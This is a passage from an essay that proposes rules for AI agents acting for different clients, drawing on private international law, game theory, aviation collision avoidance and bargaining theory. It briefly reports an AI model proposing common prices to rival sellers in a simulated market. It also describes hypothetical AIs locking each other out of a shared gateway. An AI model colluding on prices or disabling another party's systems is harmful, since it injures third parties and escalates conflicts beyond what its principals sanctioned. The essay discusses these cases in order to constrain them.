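The Hague Conference (HCCH) is trying to combine the two approaches in a treaty. In November 2025 it released its *Draft text of a future convention on parallel proceedings and related actions*, which first removes courts whose link to the dispute is too weak, then provides for a choice among the rest.

Article 6 sends a dispute over who owns land to the court where the land is. Otherwise, Article 7 gives priority to a court that the parties agreed on or whose jurisdiction the defendant has expressly accepted. It leaves exclusive choice-of-court agreements to an earlier Hague treaty. If neither article settles the matter, Article 8 lists connections that qualify a court, such as the defendant's residence or the place where a party should have performed the contract.

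Suppose a Japanese firm sells a machine to a Brazilian company, with delivery in Brazil and payment in Japan, and they disagree about whether the contract is binding. If the seller sues in Singapore, which has no listed connection to the dispute, and the buyer sues in Brazil, the Singapore court must defer to the Brazilian court, even if the seller sued first. If the seller sues in Japan instead, both courts may have a connection, in which case Article 9 governs which one proceeds.

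The drafters have not agreed on how to make that choice. Under one version of Article 9, the first court decides whether the other would be more appropriate, while the other waits. Under the second version, every later court suspends its case but may then decide, at a party's request, whether to resume. The first court does not have to stop, so the Brazilian court could decide it is the better place and resume while the Japanese case continues. Even under the first version, some proposed exceptions would let the other court disagree and resume.

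Article 10 lists what the courts should consider, including the burden on the parties, access to evidence, how far each case has advanced and whether a judgment would be enforceable in the other country. HCCH's *Consultation on the draft text of a possible convention* explains that these factors should help courts save costs and fully resolve the dispute. Several factors are still in square brackets, which mark wording the drafters have not settled. Unlike in *Gasser*, a party can ask the suspended court to resume if the chosen court has not given judgment within a reasonable time or is unlikely to do so.

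Judges would also be able to exchange information, by default through the parties. A country could instead allow direct contact, messages through a central authority, or joint hearings in which each court kept control of its own case. A court could go ahead despite the other rules to avoid a denial of justice, for example if a deadline to sue had passed in the other country. It could also act against an abuse of process, such as a first suit brought in bad faith to frustrate another. These exceptions would keep some bad-faith suits from blocking other cases, but two courts may disagree about when the exceptions apply.

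The scheme is looser for related actions, where the parties or issues differ slightly. Each court decides whether one court should hear all the cases and, if so, which one. The courts have to combine the cases only if they agree.

Even the initial filter is a compromise. EAPIL's *The Jurisdiction Project at the HCCH* (2025) reports that some members of the drafting group wanted to delete the list of connections, while others considered keeping it a condition of accepting the more open test in Article 9.

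A public consultation on the draft closed in January 2026 and drew 72 responses. Weller and Czubaiko-Güntgen (2026), in *Yes, in principle, but not quite there yet…*, counted 54 in favour of the project, but 40 of those wanted substantial changes. Seven were seriously sceptical and seven effectively opposed. The respondents chose to take part and were mostly lawyers, scholars and judges, so these figures do not show how many governments would join.

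Respondents complained most often that the definitions of parallel proceedings and related actions were too vague. More of them favoured the version of Article 9 that gives the first decision to the first court than the alternative, but many disliked both. The Law Reform Institute in the United States warned that the first version would reward suing in a slow court. Scholars at Dalian Maritime University in China expected national courts to interpret the criteria in their own way. Richard Fentiman, an English legal scholar, doubted that parallel cases were common enough to justify a treaty and thought national law dealt with them better.

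Respondents also disagreed about anti-suit injunctions, which the draft does not mention. These are court orders that forbid a party to bring or continue a case in another court. The German Council on Private International Law wanted to ban them between member countries, while an English commercial judge wanted to keep them as a way to enforce the parties' choice of court. Weller and Czubaiko-Güntgen, who also submitted a response, favour a ban. They describe how one court's injunction can provoke an order against it, and then another in reply. A rule about suspending lawsuits does not prevent this escalation unless it also covers injunctions.

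Urgent protective measures are another gap. In *Position Paper*, EAPIL's response, Cuniberti, Fillers and colleagues (2026) want the treaty to exclude these measures expressly. They point out that an order freezing assets usually concerns a different matter from the main lawsuit, so the two don't count as parallel proceedings. In the European Union, if a court has no jurisdiction over the main dispute, its protective measures take effect only in its own state's territory. For the hospital's AI and the home-care firm's AI, this gap matters more than the rules for the main lawsuit, because cutting off a gateway resembles an urgent protective order.

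According to HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026), its governing council decided in March 2026 to wait until its 2027 meeting to confirm whether to begin formal negotiations on the treaty. It asked HCCH staff to analyse the consultation responses by the end of September 2026. If the council goes ahead, the negotiating meeting will take place in October or November 2027, and a diplomatic conference would still have to settle the final text.

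### Fixed rules for choosing the law

Once a court has a case, it may still have to decide which state's law governs. The traditional method uses a connecting factor, a fact that links the dispute to one state. For land, it is usually the land's location. For accidental harm, the EU's Rome II regulation of 2007 generally uses the place where the damage occurred. If a German skier injures a Polish skier in Austria, Austrian law applies, unless both skiers live in Germany, in which case German law applies. The regulation makes an exception for cases manifestly more closely connected with another country.

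This can lead courts in different countries to the same result, so parties gain less by suing first. But the courts must classify the dispute the same way. If one court treats an injury as a breach of contract and another as an accident, they may use different connecting factors and apply different laws.

When a fixed factor decides whose law applies, the result can also depend on a detail that matters little to either state. In *Milliken v. Pratt* (1878), Sarah Pratt of Massachusetts had signed a guarantee of up to $500 for her husband's debts to a firm in Maine. At the time, Maine law let a married woman guarantee her husband's debts, but Massachusetts law did not. Her husband posted the guarantee to Maine, where the firm acted on it by supplying him with goods. The Massachusetts court held that the contract was therefore made in Maine, applied Maine law and found her liable. Under the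 same reasoning, she would not have been liable if the firm had accepted the guarantee in Massachusetts.

### False and true conflicts

The American law professor Brainerd Currie used this case in a 1958 essay to argue that courts should look at what each law is for. The Massachusetts law was meant to protect married women, and the Maine law was meant to let Maine creditors rely on their contracts. If, as Currie assumed, each state is mainly concerned with its own residents, the place of contracting no longer decides which law applies.

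| Woman's home | Creditor's home | State with an interest in applying its law | Currie's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | Massachusetts | False conflict |
| Maine | Maine | Maine | False conflict |
| Massachusetts | Maine | Both | True conflict |
| Maine | Massachusetts | Neither | Unprovided-for case |

In a false conflict, only one state's purpose is at stake, so the court should apply that state's law. If both parties lived in Massachusetts but completed the contract in Maine, applying Maine law would defeat Massachusetts's protection without helping a Maine creditor. The actual case was a true conflict because both states' purposes were at stake. In true conflicts, Currie generally told courts to apply their own state's law, because he thought legislatures should rank the interests of two states.

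Sarah Pratt would then have won in Massachusetts and lost in Maine. Each side would have had a strong reason to sue first in the court it preferred, and under a first-filed rule, whoever filed first would have determined the outcome. Currie's method is most useful where a court can show that only one state has something at stake, but even then the court has to infer the purpose of a law. Lea Brilmayer, another American legal scholar, objected in 1980 that judges might be inventing these purposes instead of finding them, and that the method tended to favour local residents and local law.

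In 1963, William Baxter, also an American law professor, proposed a way to resolve true conflicts that he called comparative impairment. The court compares how much each state's policy would suffer if the court did not apply that state's law to this type of case, and applies the law of the state whose policy would suffer more. This is not always the state with the more important policy, because even a very important policy may lose little from an exception for a few foreign cases.

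California's Supreme Court adopted this method in *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976). A Nevada casino had advertised for Californian customers and served two of them until they were drunk. On the drive home, their car hit a motorcyclist in California. California allowed victims to sue whoever had served the alcohol, but Nevada did not. The court thought that exempting Nevada bars that sought Californian customers would seriously weaken California's protection. In its view, Nevada would lose less under California law, because the added liability would fall only on businesses that sought those customers. The court therefore applied California law.

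The result favoured the court's own state, but the method does not always do so. Two years later, in *Offshore Rental v. Continental Oil*, the same court applied Louisiana law against a Californian company that sought compensation for an injury to one of its executives. The court considered the Californian rule outdated and little used, so California would lose little if it was not applied. But a few cases are not enough to show that judges are neutral. Baxter himself wanted federal courts to make these comparisons between American states, because a state's own judges might find it hard to be impartial.

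### When each state points to the other

When a court's rules direct it to another state's law, it may also apply that state's rules for choosing the law, and those may point back to the court's own law. Lawyers call this *renvoi*, French for "sending back". In the *Forgo* case, which ended in 1882, a man from Bavaria had lived most of his life in France and died there without a will. French courts looked to Bavarian law, under which his mother's relatives would have inherited. But Bavaria's rules pointed to the law of the place where he had actually lived. The French courts accepted the reference back and applied French law, so his estate went to the French state.

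Courts that accept the reference back can still disagree. Suppose state A uses the law of a dead person's nationality, state B uses the law of the person's home, and a citizen of B dies while living in A. Without *renvoi*, A's court applies B's law and B's court applies A's law. If both accept one reference back, each applies its own law, so they still disagree. They would agree if one court kept to a fixed rule and the other tried to decide as the first would. If each tried to decide as the other would, neither would reach an answer.

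EU law avoids this problem for most contracts and accidents by excluding *renvoi*. A court applies the chosen state's ordinary law and ignores that state's rules for choosing another state's law. This gives consistent results among the member states because their courts use the same connecting factors.

### The public-policy exception

Even after choosing a foreign law, a court can refuse to apply it if the result would violate its own state's basic principles. In *Loucks v. Standard Oil* (1918), the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned that a foreign rule is not offensive merely because it differs from the local one. In *Mertz v. Mertz* (1936), however, New York's highest court refused to hear a New York woman's claim for damages from her husband over a car accident in Connecticut. It refused because New York did not allow such claims between spouses, although Connecticut did.

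After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq seized ten aircraft belonging to Kuwait Airways, took them to Iraq and passed a decree transferring the airline's property to Iraqi Airways. English courts would normally decide who owned the aircraft under Iraqi law, because the aircraft were in Iraq. But in *Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to recognize the decree because it was part of a flagrant breach of international law. The judges could rely on a standard that other states had accepted, so their refusal depended less on English preferences.

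Courts can already refuse to apply foreign law on public policy grounds, and the Hague draft would let them refuse to suspend a lawsuit on the same grounds. Under Article 21, a court could keep a case if giving it up would be "manifestly incompatible" with its state's public policy. HCCH explains that this high threshold should limit the exception to intolerable results. The article sets a much lower threshold for national security and sovereignty, since a court could keep a case that merely "may involve" those interests. The drafters have put the whole article in brackets and have not decided whether the treaty needs it. As drafted, a court would judge for itself whether its own state's security was involved, and the other court could not review that decision.

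## The case for giving protective AIs similar rules

States have mostly kept their overlapping powers and agreed on an order for using them. Germany and the United States can both prosecute the same soldier, but a treaty settles which has priority. Protective AIs could work the same way. Each AI would keep protecting its own client, and the clients would agree beforehand when each AI acts, when it waits and what it may never do to the other.

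The best argument for giving protective AIs similar rules is that their clients would have to share very little. The hospital and the home-care firm do not need to agree on how much a missed alarm matters, show each other their patients' records or inspect each other's software. Their AIs only have to interpret a few facts the same way, such as which one gave notice first. The AIs could do this in under a second, while a phone call between two engineers might take longer than the whole exchange at the gateway. Courts could still decide afterwards who pays.

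### Five rules borrowed from states

Clients could adapt the NATO agreement on troops by deciding which AI has the first right to take each kind of measure. The other AI could ask for a waiver, and an AI that decides not to use its right would have to notify the other at once. The hospital's AI might go first on isolating infected equipment, and the firm's AI on routing alarms. Cutting off the gateway falls into both categories, so the contract also has to settle which AI goes first in such cases.

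Under a first-notice rule modeled on *lis pendens*, the AI that first gives notice of a measure would go ahead, and the other would take no step on the same matter. The EU had to define when a lawsuit begins and what counts as the same dispute, and the clients would need similar definitions. A log that neither client controls could record when each notice was given, and "close the gateway" and "keep the gateway open" would have to count as the same matter. Notices would also need to expire, or an AI could block the other by filing one and then doing nothing, much as a debtor can delay a claim by suing first in a slow court, a tactic known as the Italian torpedo.

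Under a third rule, modelled on *forum non conveniens* and the Hague draft, the better-placed AI acts. The clients might choose it by asking which AI has better evidence of the danger, which can reverse its measure sooner and which can do more to limit harm to the other side. The chosen AI would also have to protect both clients, because otherwise the firm's AI, if chosen, would leave the gateway open.

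The child protection convention adds a rule for emergencies. Under a similar rule, an AI could respond to immediate harm even when another AI is responsible for the lasting solution, but only with a measure it can reverse. The measure would lapse once the responsible AI had dealt with the danger. An objection from that AI would not be enough to end it.

The last rule bans measures aimed at disabling the other AI, such as deleting its accounts or blocking its connections. Some respondents to the Hague consultation wanted a similar ban on anti-suit injunctions. The clients should define these measures by their effect, because an AI can describe almost any lockout as a precaution. The ban also needs an exception for accounts whose controller cannot be verified, because otherwise it could protect an intruder.

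### The gateway under each rule

The hourly losses are the same as before: 50 for the hospital if the gateway stays open, or 2 for the hospital and 200 for the firm's patients if it closes. Suppose the firm's AI can also install a filter that lets only alarms through, because it knows what a genuine alarm looks like. Installing it takes ten minutes, and a full hour behind it would cost the hospital 8 and the patients 4. If losses build up evenly, the first hour looks like this:

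| Rule | What happens | Hospital's loss | Patients' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital has the first right | Gateway closed | 2 | 200 |
| Firm has the first right | Gateway open | 50 | 0 |
| First notice wins | Closed if the hospital was first, open if the firm was | 2 or 50 | 200 or 0 |
| Better-placed AI acts | Open for ten minutes, then behind the filter | 15 | 3 |
| Emergency measure that lapses | Closed for ten minutes, then behind the filter | 7 | 37 |

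A right to ask for a waiver would not change the outcome here if the hospital's AI were free to refuse. The firm's AI could ask it to reopen the gateway as soon as the filter is ready, but this would raise the hospital's loss from 2 to 7, so a client-bounded AI would refuse. Germany waived far more cases than most hosts once waiver became the default. The clients could copy this by requiring a waiver whenever the alternative adds no more than, say, 10 to the loss of the first AI's client. The hospital's AI would then have to accept the filter, which adds only 5.

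The emergency rule gives the firm's AI a strong reason to hurry, because its patients are losing more than 3 units a minute until the filter is ready. The rule about the better-placed AI produces the lowest total loss, but only if both AIs agree on which of them that is. The hospital's AI has more information about the infection, and the firm's AI has more about the alarms. If each considers itself better placed, one closes the gateway and the other reopens it.

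When the clients sign the contract, they may not know who will give notice first. If each is equally likely to be first, the hospital loses an average of 26 under a first-notice rule and the patients lose an average of 100. Both sides do better under either of the last two rules in the table, though the hospital prefers the emergency rule and the firm prefers the other.

The ban on disabling measures keeps the conflict from spreading. It is not in the table because it does not determine whether the gateway stays open. When the hospital's AI creates its administrator account, the firm's AI may object or ask for a reason, but it may not delete the account and change the passwords. Without a lockout for the hospital's AI to misread, the later steps do not happen.

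The ban also makes a lockout better evidence of an attack. In the earlier calculation, the hospital's AI assumed a 30% chance that a clean gateway would impose a lockout, so a lockout raised the chance of infection to 43%. If the ban cuts that 30% to 1%, the chance of infection after a lockout rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.008), or 96%. The hospital's AI would then have good reason to treat the gateway as hostile.

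The rules work best together. The ban would always apply, and the emergency rule would cover the first few minutes. The ranking would determine which AI has to find a lasting solution, and the time of notice would matter only if the ranking didn't settle this.

### What a priority rule is worth

Game theory helps explain why an AI might follow such a rule even if nobody enforces it. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed how animals settle contests over something both want, such as a territory. Their model, now known as the hawk-dove game, applies to any two players who can fight or back down and who come to adopt whichever behaviour benefits them most.

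The prize is worth V, and the loser of a fight loses C. If only one player is willing to fight, it takes the prize and the other gets nothing. If neither is willing, each has an even chance of the prize, for an average gain of V/2. If both fight, each is equally likely to gain V or lose C, for an average of (V − C)/2. With V = 4 and C = 10, each player loses an average of 3 in a fight.

Suppose the players have no rule and each fights with probability *p*. Fighting is worth −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*), and backing down is worth 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, which is V/C, so neither player can then gain by changing its behaviour. A fight breaks out in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of encounters, and each player's average payoff is 1.2.

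Now suppose that whoever reaches the prize first keeps it. The first to arrive gets 4 and the latecomer gets 0, so a player that arrives first half the time averages 2. A latecomer that challenges the holder loses 3 on average, so it does better to back down, and the convention holds without a court to enforce it.

A rule that the first holder keeps the prize can be stable even if that holder is no stronger than the rival and needs the prize no more. Maynard Smith and Parker found that the opposite rule, in which the latecomer wins, is also stable if the two roles are otherwise equal. Two clients who disagree about who deserves priority might therefore still accept an arbitrary rule, as long as both AIs apply the same one.

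### When the rule stops working

The convention fails once the value of the prize (V) exceeds the loss from a lost fight (C). If the prize is worth 12 and losing a fight still means a loss of 10, a latecomer who fights averages 1, more than the 0 it gets by backing down. This is a serious problem for software, because changing a password takes almost no effort, while the firm's patients could lose 200. The clients could raise the cost of fighting with a large contractual penalty, or lower the stakes by adding a second alarm route.

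A rule can also fail because the same side always loses. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that a convention under which intruders give way to owners partly determines the value of winning and the harm from losing a fight. If owners keep their territories for life and animals can breed only on a territory, an animal without one has almost nothing to lose by fighting. Grafen called this the desperado effect. The convention is more likely to survive among speckled wood butterflies, which compete for patches of sunlight, because the patches soon move and a loser can find another.

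If priority at the gateway went to whoever installed the equipment, the hospital would always have it, so the firm's AI would have little reason to keep following the rule. A ranking that gives each side priority over some measures, as the NATO agreement does, avoids this.

Some of the fights return when players are unsure who was first. In the example with V = 4 and C = 10, each player gets 2 on average when the convention works and −3 when both fight. If both fight in a share *q* of encounters, the average is 2 − 5*q*, which falls to 1.2, the same as with no rule, when *q* reaches 16%. However, *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* (2014) found that respect for ownership can be stable under a wider range of conditions if intruders sometimes mistakenly believe they are the owners. The clients would still avoid fights by keeping a reliable log.

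Players may also spend money or effort on being first. Suppose the one that spends more gets priority, and neither gets its spending back. Two equally matched players competing for a prize worth 4 will spend 2 each on average, which uses up the whole gain. With no rule, they would have gained 1.2 on average. If one player can match the other's speed by spending half as much, it gains 2 on average and the other gains nothing, so the rule favours the client with the faster system.

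Racing for priority would also lead protective AIs to make worse decisions. Checking whether a gateway is infected takes time, and an AI that stops to check may lose priority to one that acts on a weak suspicion. A ranking in the contract avoids most of the race because priority no longer depends on speed. The clients may still argue over the ranking, but they do so once, before an emergency.

### Five kinds of conflict on a network

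Telecoms engineers have already worked on a similar problem, because several automated systems often control the same network. *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management* (Janz, Camacho and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of conflict and matches them with remedies. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet engineers that may still change, and it reports no experiments. The examples below adapt its categories to the gateway.

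| Kind of conflict | Example at the gateway | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Hard contradiction | One AI needs the gateway closed and the other needs it open | Refuse or renegotiate a request, or apply a priority rule |
| Soft contradiction | A security scan and the alarms need more capacity than there is | Negotiate, divide the capacity, set prices or use a priority queue |
| Action and ordering | One AI closes a connection and the other reopens it | Detect the conflict beforehand and make the AIs take turns |
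| Impact-level | Shutting down a different server slows the alarms | Test both measures in a simulation and check the effects afterwards |
| Goal against fixed setting | The filter conflicts with a firewall rule that an engineer set by hand | Turn the setting into a goal the AIs can discuss, or decide which prevails |

A fixed order of priority suits the first and third kinds best, and it can also settle the fifth. It is less useful for soft contradictions, which Janz and colleagues consider the most common in practice, because the best answer is often a compromise. They also warn that a coordinator who imposes priorities copes poorly when many agents have conflicting preferences.

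Impact-level conflicts are the hardest, because nothing looks wrong until both measures are running. In one of the draft's examples, a phone company increases the capacity of one slice, a share of its network set aside for a particular service. The radio software takes capacity from a neighbouring slice within a fraction of a second, but the routing software needs seconds or minutes to adjust, and a third program is already admitting more users. All three programs work correctly, but the neighbouring slice's users temporarily get a slow connection. A priority rule would not help unless somebody noticed the conflict beforehand.

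Janz and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. In the first, permissions, prohibitions and priorities rule out unacceptable measures. Another mechanism, such as negotiation, then chooses among the rest. A simulation tests the chosen measure before it takes effect. If something still goes wrong, the system returns to its last working configuration and alerts an operator. The five rules for protective AIs would mostly belong to the first layer.

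The draft's preferred solution is to place each agent inside a management domain, a part of the network under a single authority that can settle disputes. It describes two equal agents changing the same equipment as the hardest arrangement to coordinate, and advises most operators to redesign any system arranged this way. The hospital and the firm cannot easily follow this advice, because neither wants to put its AI under the other's control.

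### Negotiation and procedure on a power grid

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* tested its three methods on a simulated grid. Two agents built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet had to agree on how to use the same diesel generators and batteries during one evening hour. The cost agent's goal called for running the generators and discharging the batteries because grid power was expensive. The resilience agent's goal called for saving fuel and charging the batteries in case of an emergency.

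The researchers compared the methods over 20 trials. They scored each agent's results from 0, the worst possible outcome for its goal, to 1, the best.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint between the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Negotiation gave both agents a better average result than the fixed procedure, but its results varied more between trials. The researchers also judged those results less fair because the two agents did not give up similar amounts.

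The procedure had the advantage of always producing an answer. In one trial, the agents still disagreed after ten rounds because the resilience agent would not let the batteries discharge, so the procedure imposed its latest weighted average of their proposals. Direct negotiation has no such fallback unless the parties agree on one beforehand.

This is only indirect evidence about priority rules. The procedure gave more weight to whichever agent compromised more and never gave either the first right to act. The agents could also split the quantities they were choosing, while the gateway may have to be either open or closed. The cost agent's sample instructions warned that it would not be considered in future if the parties failed to agree within ten rounds, which may have encouraged it to compromise.

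### Collision avoidance in the air

Airliners have used a first-notice rule since the 1990s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works independently of air traffic controllers, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the first aircraft to detect the danger usually selects a direction and sends the other a message that restricts it to the opposite direction.

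When both aircraft detect the danger at once and choose the same direction, the one with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, reverses its choice. Newer versions of TCAS can also change direction once if the encounter develops differently from the forecast. Only the aircraft with the lower address can start this change, and the other has to follow.

TCAS is also a temporary emergency measure. Pilots should follow an active instruction to climb or descend even if a controller has told them to do something else, unless following it would be unsafe. Once the danger has passed, they return to their assigned altitude, and the controller is again responsible for keeping them apart from other traffic. Safety studies cited by the FAA estimated that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would cause a few itself.

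TCAS shows that two machines can apply a priority rule within seconds, even when their owners have never dealt with each other. But its task is easier than the one at the gateway, because both crews want to avoid a collision and it usually matters little to either crew which one climbs. At the gateway, the AI that gives way exposes its own client to harm, so it has more reason to break the rule. Experiments with AI agents can help show how often they would break it.

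On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found that the controller in Zurich had noticed the danger too late and told the Tupolev to descend (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004). TCAS, which both aircraft had, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after TCAS first told the Boeing to descend.

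The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an aviation blog's account of the accident, even the pilot's guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller came first. FlightGlobal quoted the investigators as saying that clear instructions were essential, because the only response TCAS allows is to follow it. In November 2003, the UN's civil aviation agency ruled that TCAS takes precedence over a controller.

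Protective AIs would need a similar rule about people. If a hospital engineer orders the hospital's AI to close the gateway when the agreement requires it to wait, a ranking of the two AIs does not settle whether it should follow the engineer or the agreement. The clients would have to include their own staff in the ranking.

The designers of TCAS also had to prepare for pilots who ignored it. After the Überlingen collision and a near-collision in Japan the year before, they changed the software to recognize when two nearby aircraft are both climbing or both descending because one pilot has not followed instructions. TCAS can then reverse its advice. The rules for protective AIs would also need a fallback for when the other side does not comply.

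### The closest existing proposals

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests three ways to use law in designing AI systems. Developers could train the systems to follow legal rules, use methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, or treat legal institutions as a "structural blueprint" for trust and cooperation. The last idea comes closest to giving protective AIs rules like those between states. But the paper's examples of such structures are the duties of agents, a fiduciary's loyalty and the rights of shareholders, which mostly govern how someone treats the people they serve.

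Kolt and colleagues discuss conflicts between states' laws for a different purpose: they want an AI to work out which country's law it should follow. The answer could depend on where the AI operates, or on the location of its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects. An AI could use location data and contracts to find out, then look up the relevant rules in a legal database. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which of these connections matters.

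This would help if the hospital and the firm were in different countries, since their AIs might otherwise follow different laws. But two AIs that follow the same law can still clash if that law allows both of their measures, so they also need a rule about which acts first.

The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the software company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, addresses the more practical problem of proving later what terms the parties agreed on when AI agents buy and sell for businesses. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (2026), an agent retrieves the terms before it commits to a deal. The protocol turns them into a unique digital fingerprint, which it attaches to the payment. Either party can later use the fingerprint to prove which terms applied, including the governing law and the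 dispute resolution procedure.

The hospital and the firm could record their priority rules in a similar way, so that the two AIs could check that they had the same version. But the protocol would not make either AI follow the rules. It does not block transactions or make agreements enforceable. In the American Arbitration Association's podcast episode about the protocol, *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* (2026), the association's president, Bridget McCormack, presents it as a solution to a narrow problem. The protocol does not correct an AI's mistakes or settle whether an agent had the authority to act.

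Neither proposal ranks rights to act, provides for emergency measures that expire, or bans disabling another client's AI. The Internet-Draft includes priorities and prohibitions, but it gives no rules for when an agent should waive its priority or how long an emergency measure may last.

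## The case for bargaining instead of rules of priority

Jurisdiction rules settle who may act or decide, but many conflicts between protective AIs are about who gets what. In the example of the two clients who have each lost 8,000, their AIs trace the stolen money to one account holding 10,000. Under a first-notice rule, the client with the slightly faster AI recovers 8,000 and the other recovers 2,000. Both clients might prefer an equal split, or one might accept 4,500 today rather than wait a month for 5,000. Supporters of bargaining want AIs to look for such deals themselves, because people who write rules in advance can't know what each client will need when a conflict arises.

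### The hope of cheap bargains

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if it is clear who holds a right, and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whichever of them holds it. In the first hour, closing the gateway causes losses of 2 for the hospital and 200 for the patients. Keeping it open causes a loss of 50 for the hospital, and using the firm's filter causes losses of 15 for the hospital and 3 for the patients. This example assumes that the firm treats its patients' losses as its own and that either client can pay the other.

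| Who has the right to decide | Without a deal | With a deal | Payments that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Gateway closed | Filter | Firm pays between 13 and 197 |
| Firm | Gateway open | Filter | Hospital pays between 3 and 35 |

The clients choose the filter either way, because it costs them 18 in total, compared with 202 for closing the gateway and 50 for leaving it open. Payment also avoids a weakness of client-bounded AIs, because the hospital's AI will accept the filter if its own client receives more than 13.

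Bargaining still needs a priority rule, because which client already holds the right determines who pays. If both clients believe they hold it, each will wait for the other to pay.

People rarely strike bargains this small, because finding the other party, agreeing on terms and enforcing them would cost more than the deal is worth. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. They also expect new problems, such as congestion and unclear prices, and regard the net effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

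Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, apply bargaining to copyright. They count about 280 licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies, but an individual blogger or photographer has little power to demand one. In their example, a novelist called Alice has an AI agent that offers her work free for non-commercial text mining and charges $0.10 for commercial use. An AI company's agent can accept the offer, refuse it or propose other terms in a split second, without involving Alice.

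Such agents can miss deals that would suit both sides. If Alice's agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the buyer's agent leaves after two, they never agree. The agents of two co-authors may give different answers about the same book. Agents can also agree too easily, at the expense of people outside the deal. Jurcys and Fenwick cite a February 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival sellers in a simulated market. Jurcys and Fenwick want existing law, technical protocols and a supervisor of the whole market to limit these failures, so their bargaining system needs many rules of its own.

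Easy negotiation also helps less when many parties each do a little of the damage. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce the income people can spend on all the firms' products. Each firm gains by automating no matter what the others do, so the firms don't hold back even if negotiating takes no effort. Hundreds of clients on a shared server might have the same problem, though two clients at one gateway don't.

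Adding issues, however, can make agreement easier. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that splitting a single resource is zero-sum, but both sides can gain when they bargain over several. For example, the hospital might accept the filter in return for the gateway's full capacity at night, when it runs its security scans.

### Why a deal usually beats a fight

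Two sides can have good reason to settle even if no rule gives either the right to decide. The political scientist James Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose A and B both claim an asset worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, and the fight costs each side 15. A can therefore expect 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 15 = 25.

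A does better than by fighting with any settlement that gives it more than 45. B does better with any that leaves it more than 25, so A can get up to 75. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 suits both. The range is 30 wide because the two sides together save 30 by not fighting. For protective AIs, the fight might be a series of lockouts or a long dispute over an invoice.

However, the range reflects each side's strength, not the merits of its claim. If a better AI raised A's chance of winning to 90%, A would expect at least 75 from any settlement, even if the asset rightly belonged to B. A priority rule can protect the weaker client from this if the stronger one follows it.

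Lowering the cost of fighting also leaves less room for a deal. If automation cut the cost of a fight from 15 to 1 for each side, only splits between 59 and 61 would be better for both than fighting. AI can therefore make settlements harder to reach, even while it lowers the cost of negotiating.

### Fearon's three reasons why bargaining fails

If a deal is nearly always available, war between states is puzzling. Fearon's first explanation is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose B does not know whether A would win 80% or 40% of fights, considers both equally likely, and can make one final offer. A will accept 65 or more if it is strong, and 25 or more if it is weak.

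If B offers 65, A accepts whether it is weak or strong, and B keeps 35. If B offers 25, a weak A accepts and B keeps 75, but a strong A fights, leaving B with an average of 20 − 15 = 5. The low offer gives B 40 on average, so B makes it even though it leads to a fight half the time. A strong A could try to prevent this by announcing its strength, but a weak A would make the same announcement.

The second reason is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. This matters most when striking first is an advantage, as it is at the gateway. Suppose A wins 80% of the time if it strikes first but only 40% if B does. A can expect 80 − 15 = 65 from striking first, and B can expect 60 − 15 = 45. Together they would need 110 to hold back, but the asset is worth only 100. Even if both promised to wait, neither could rely on the other's promise.

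A coming change in strength has a similar effect. Suppose the asset yields 100 a year for three years, and a fight now would settle who controls it throughout. With a 60% chance of winning, A can expect 180 − 15 = 165 from fighting now. But B will install a better AI next year, which will cut A's chance to 20%. From then on, B would rather fight than give A more than 55 of the remaining 200. Even if B gives A the full 100 this year, A can count on at most 155 in total, so it fights now. B would promise A more to prevent this, but it would have no reason to keep the promise after the upgrade.

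Frequent upgrades could make this a common problem for AI systems.

Fearon's third reason is that the two sides may be unable to divide what they want. If one side has to get the whole asset, the only possible splits are 0 and 100, both outside the range of 45 to 75. Fearon considered this the weakest of the three explanations, because states can usually pay each other, link several issues, take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the asset would match A's odds in a fight and save the 30 that fighting would cost. The loser would still have to accept the result, so the commitment problem would remain.

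### Whether advanced AI would do better

Jesse Clifton and two co-authors considered these obstacles in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), an essay about possible future AI systems with broad abilities at or above human level. Such systems might be better able than governments to prove facts about themselves, perhaps by opening part of their program to inspection, and to bind themselves to a promise in a way the other side could check.

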